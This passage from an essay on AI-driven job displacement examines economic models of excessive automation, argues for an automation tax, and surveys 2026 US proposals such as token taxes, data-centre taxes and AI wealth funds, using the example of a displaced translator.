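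Every firm would do better if they all held back from automating in such cases. But each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do, so a voluntary agreement would not last. With the same illustrative values and a very large number of firms, the industry would automate twice as many jobs as would maximize its combined profits. More capable AI makes the problem worse, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but these gains cancel out when every firm does it.

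Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects this. The tax should equal the revenue that other firms lose, which is $15,750 in the example. The firm would then lose $7,500 by replacing the worker, so it would keep her. If reorganizing her job cost only $5,000, the firm would still gain $12,500 after the tax and would replace her. The tax therefore prevents only the automation that costs firms as a group more than it saves them.

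A tax on profits would not prevent excessive automation in the model, because it takes the same share of profit however much the firm automates. A universal basic income would not either, since people would receive it whether or not they lost their jobs. Wage insurance and successful retraining would help prevent it while also compensating displaced workers. If these workers recovered 65% of their pay instead of 30%, the ideal automation tax in the example would fall by half, and if they recovered all of it, no tax would be necessary.

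The model supports the tax, but it does not show that the money should go to workers. Even a government that cared only about profits would have reason to impose the tax. If it returned the revenue to the firms, they would still automate the right number of jobs, but Ana would receive nothing. The case for giving her some of the money depends on the earlier arguments about sharing losses.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the problem. In the basic version of the model, firms still sell everything they produce, but at lower prices. Customers therefore gain some of the revenue that firms lose, and the model's totals of wages and profits leave out this gain. Faivre and Cen do not regard the replacement of workers as an external cost in itself, though they think wider effects, such as lost payroll taxes, may be. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough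 for the damage to profits to be visible, and that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

Guerreiro and colleagues found that the best tax on robots falls to zero over time, as displaced workers retire and new ones choose their occupations knowing about automation. This fits the difference between Ana and people who enter the labour market later. An automation tax may be most useful while many workers are still in occupations they chose before they could have foreseen automation.

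### Proposals to tax AI

In 2026, American politicians made several proposals to tax AI or help displaced workers, most based on the principle that those who profit should pay. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, with contributions from the companies that benefit most from AI. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that taxes on AI and digital advertising would fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Advertising displaces few translators, so the advertising tax makes sense as a tax on large profits but not as a charge for causing displacement.

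Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. As Faivre and Cen note, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed a fund that would distribute gains from AI. If such a fund held shares in AI companies, the public would benefit when those companies did well, and nobody would have to work out which company had displaced which workers. But the fund might have little to pay out if displacement came before the profits did.

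Other proposals would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Rajan favours this tax because American employers pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI, which makes replacing people artificially cheap. He would start with a low rate and raise it gradually. He also suggests a tax credit for firms that train workers. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stayed employed, even at another firm.

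A token tax is easier to collect than a tax on automated jobs, but it is less precise. A translator who uses AI to check her terminology would pay the same rate as an agency that uses it to replace her. Faivre and Cen point out that displacement is hard to distinguish from ordinary productivity gains, so a tax on displacement alone would be difficult to administer. Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on data centres (Bramwell, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, 2026) targets displacement even less precisely, because a data centre may run software that replaces people, software that helps them, or both.

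Some of the plans would provide most of their help only in a crisis. In August, Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill against mass unemployment caused by AI. If mass unemployment occurred, the bill's token tax would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Wyden's plan for 52 weeks of unemployment benefits would also depend on a jump in the jobless rate, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports.

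Saving the most expensive measures for a crisis is reasonable, but a displaced worker's loss is no smaller because her neighbours still have jobs. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of displacement does not excuse failing to help workers now. Ana lost her work while most people kept theirs, so she would get neither the extra weeks of benefits nor one of the new jobs.
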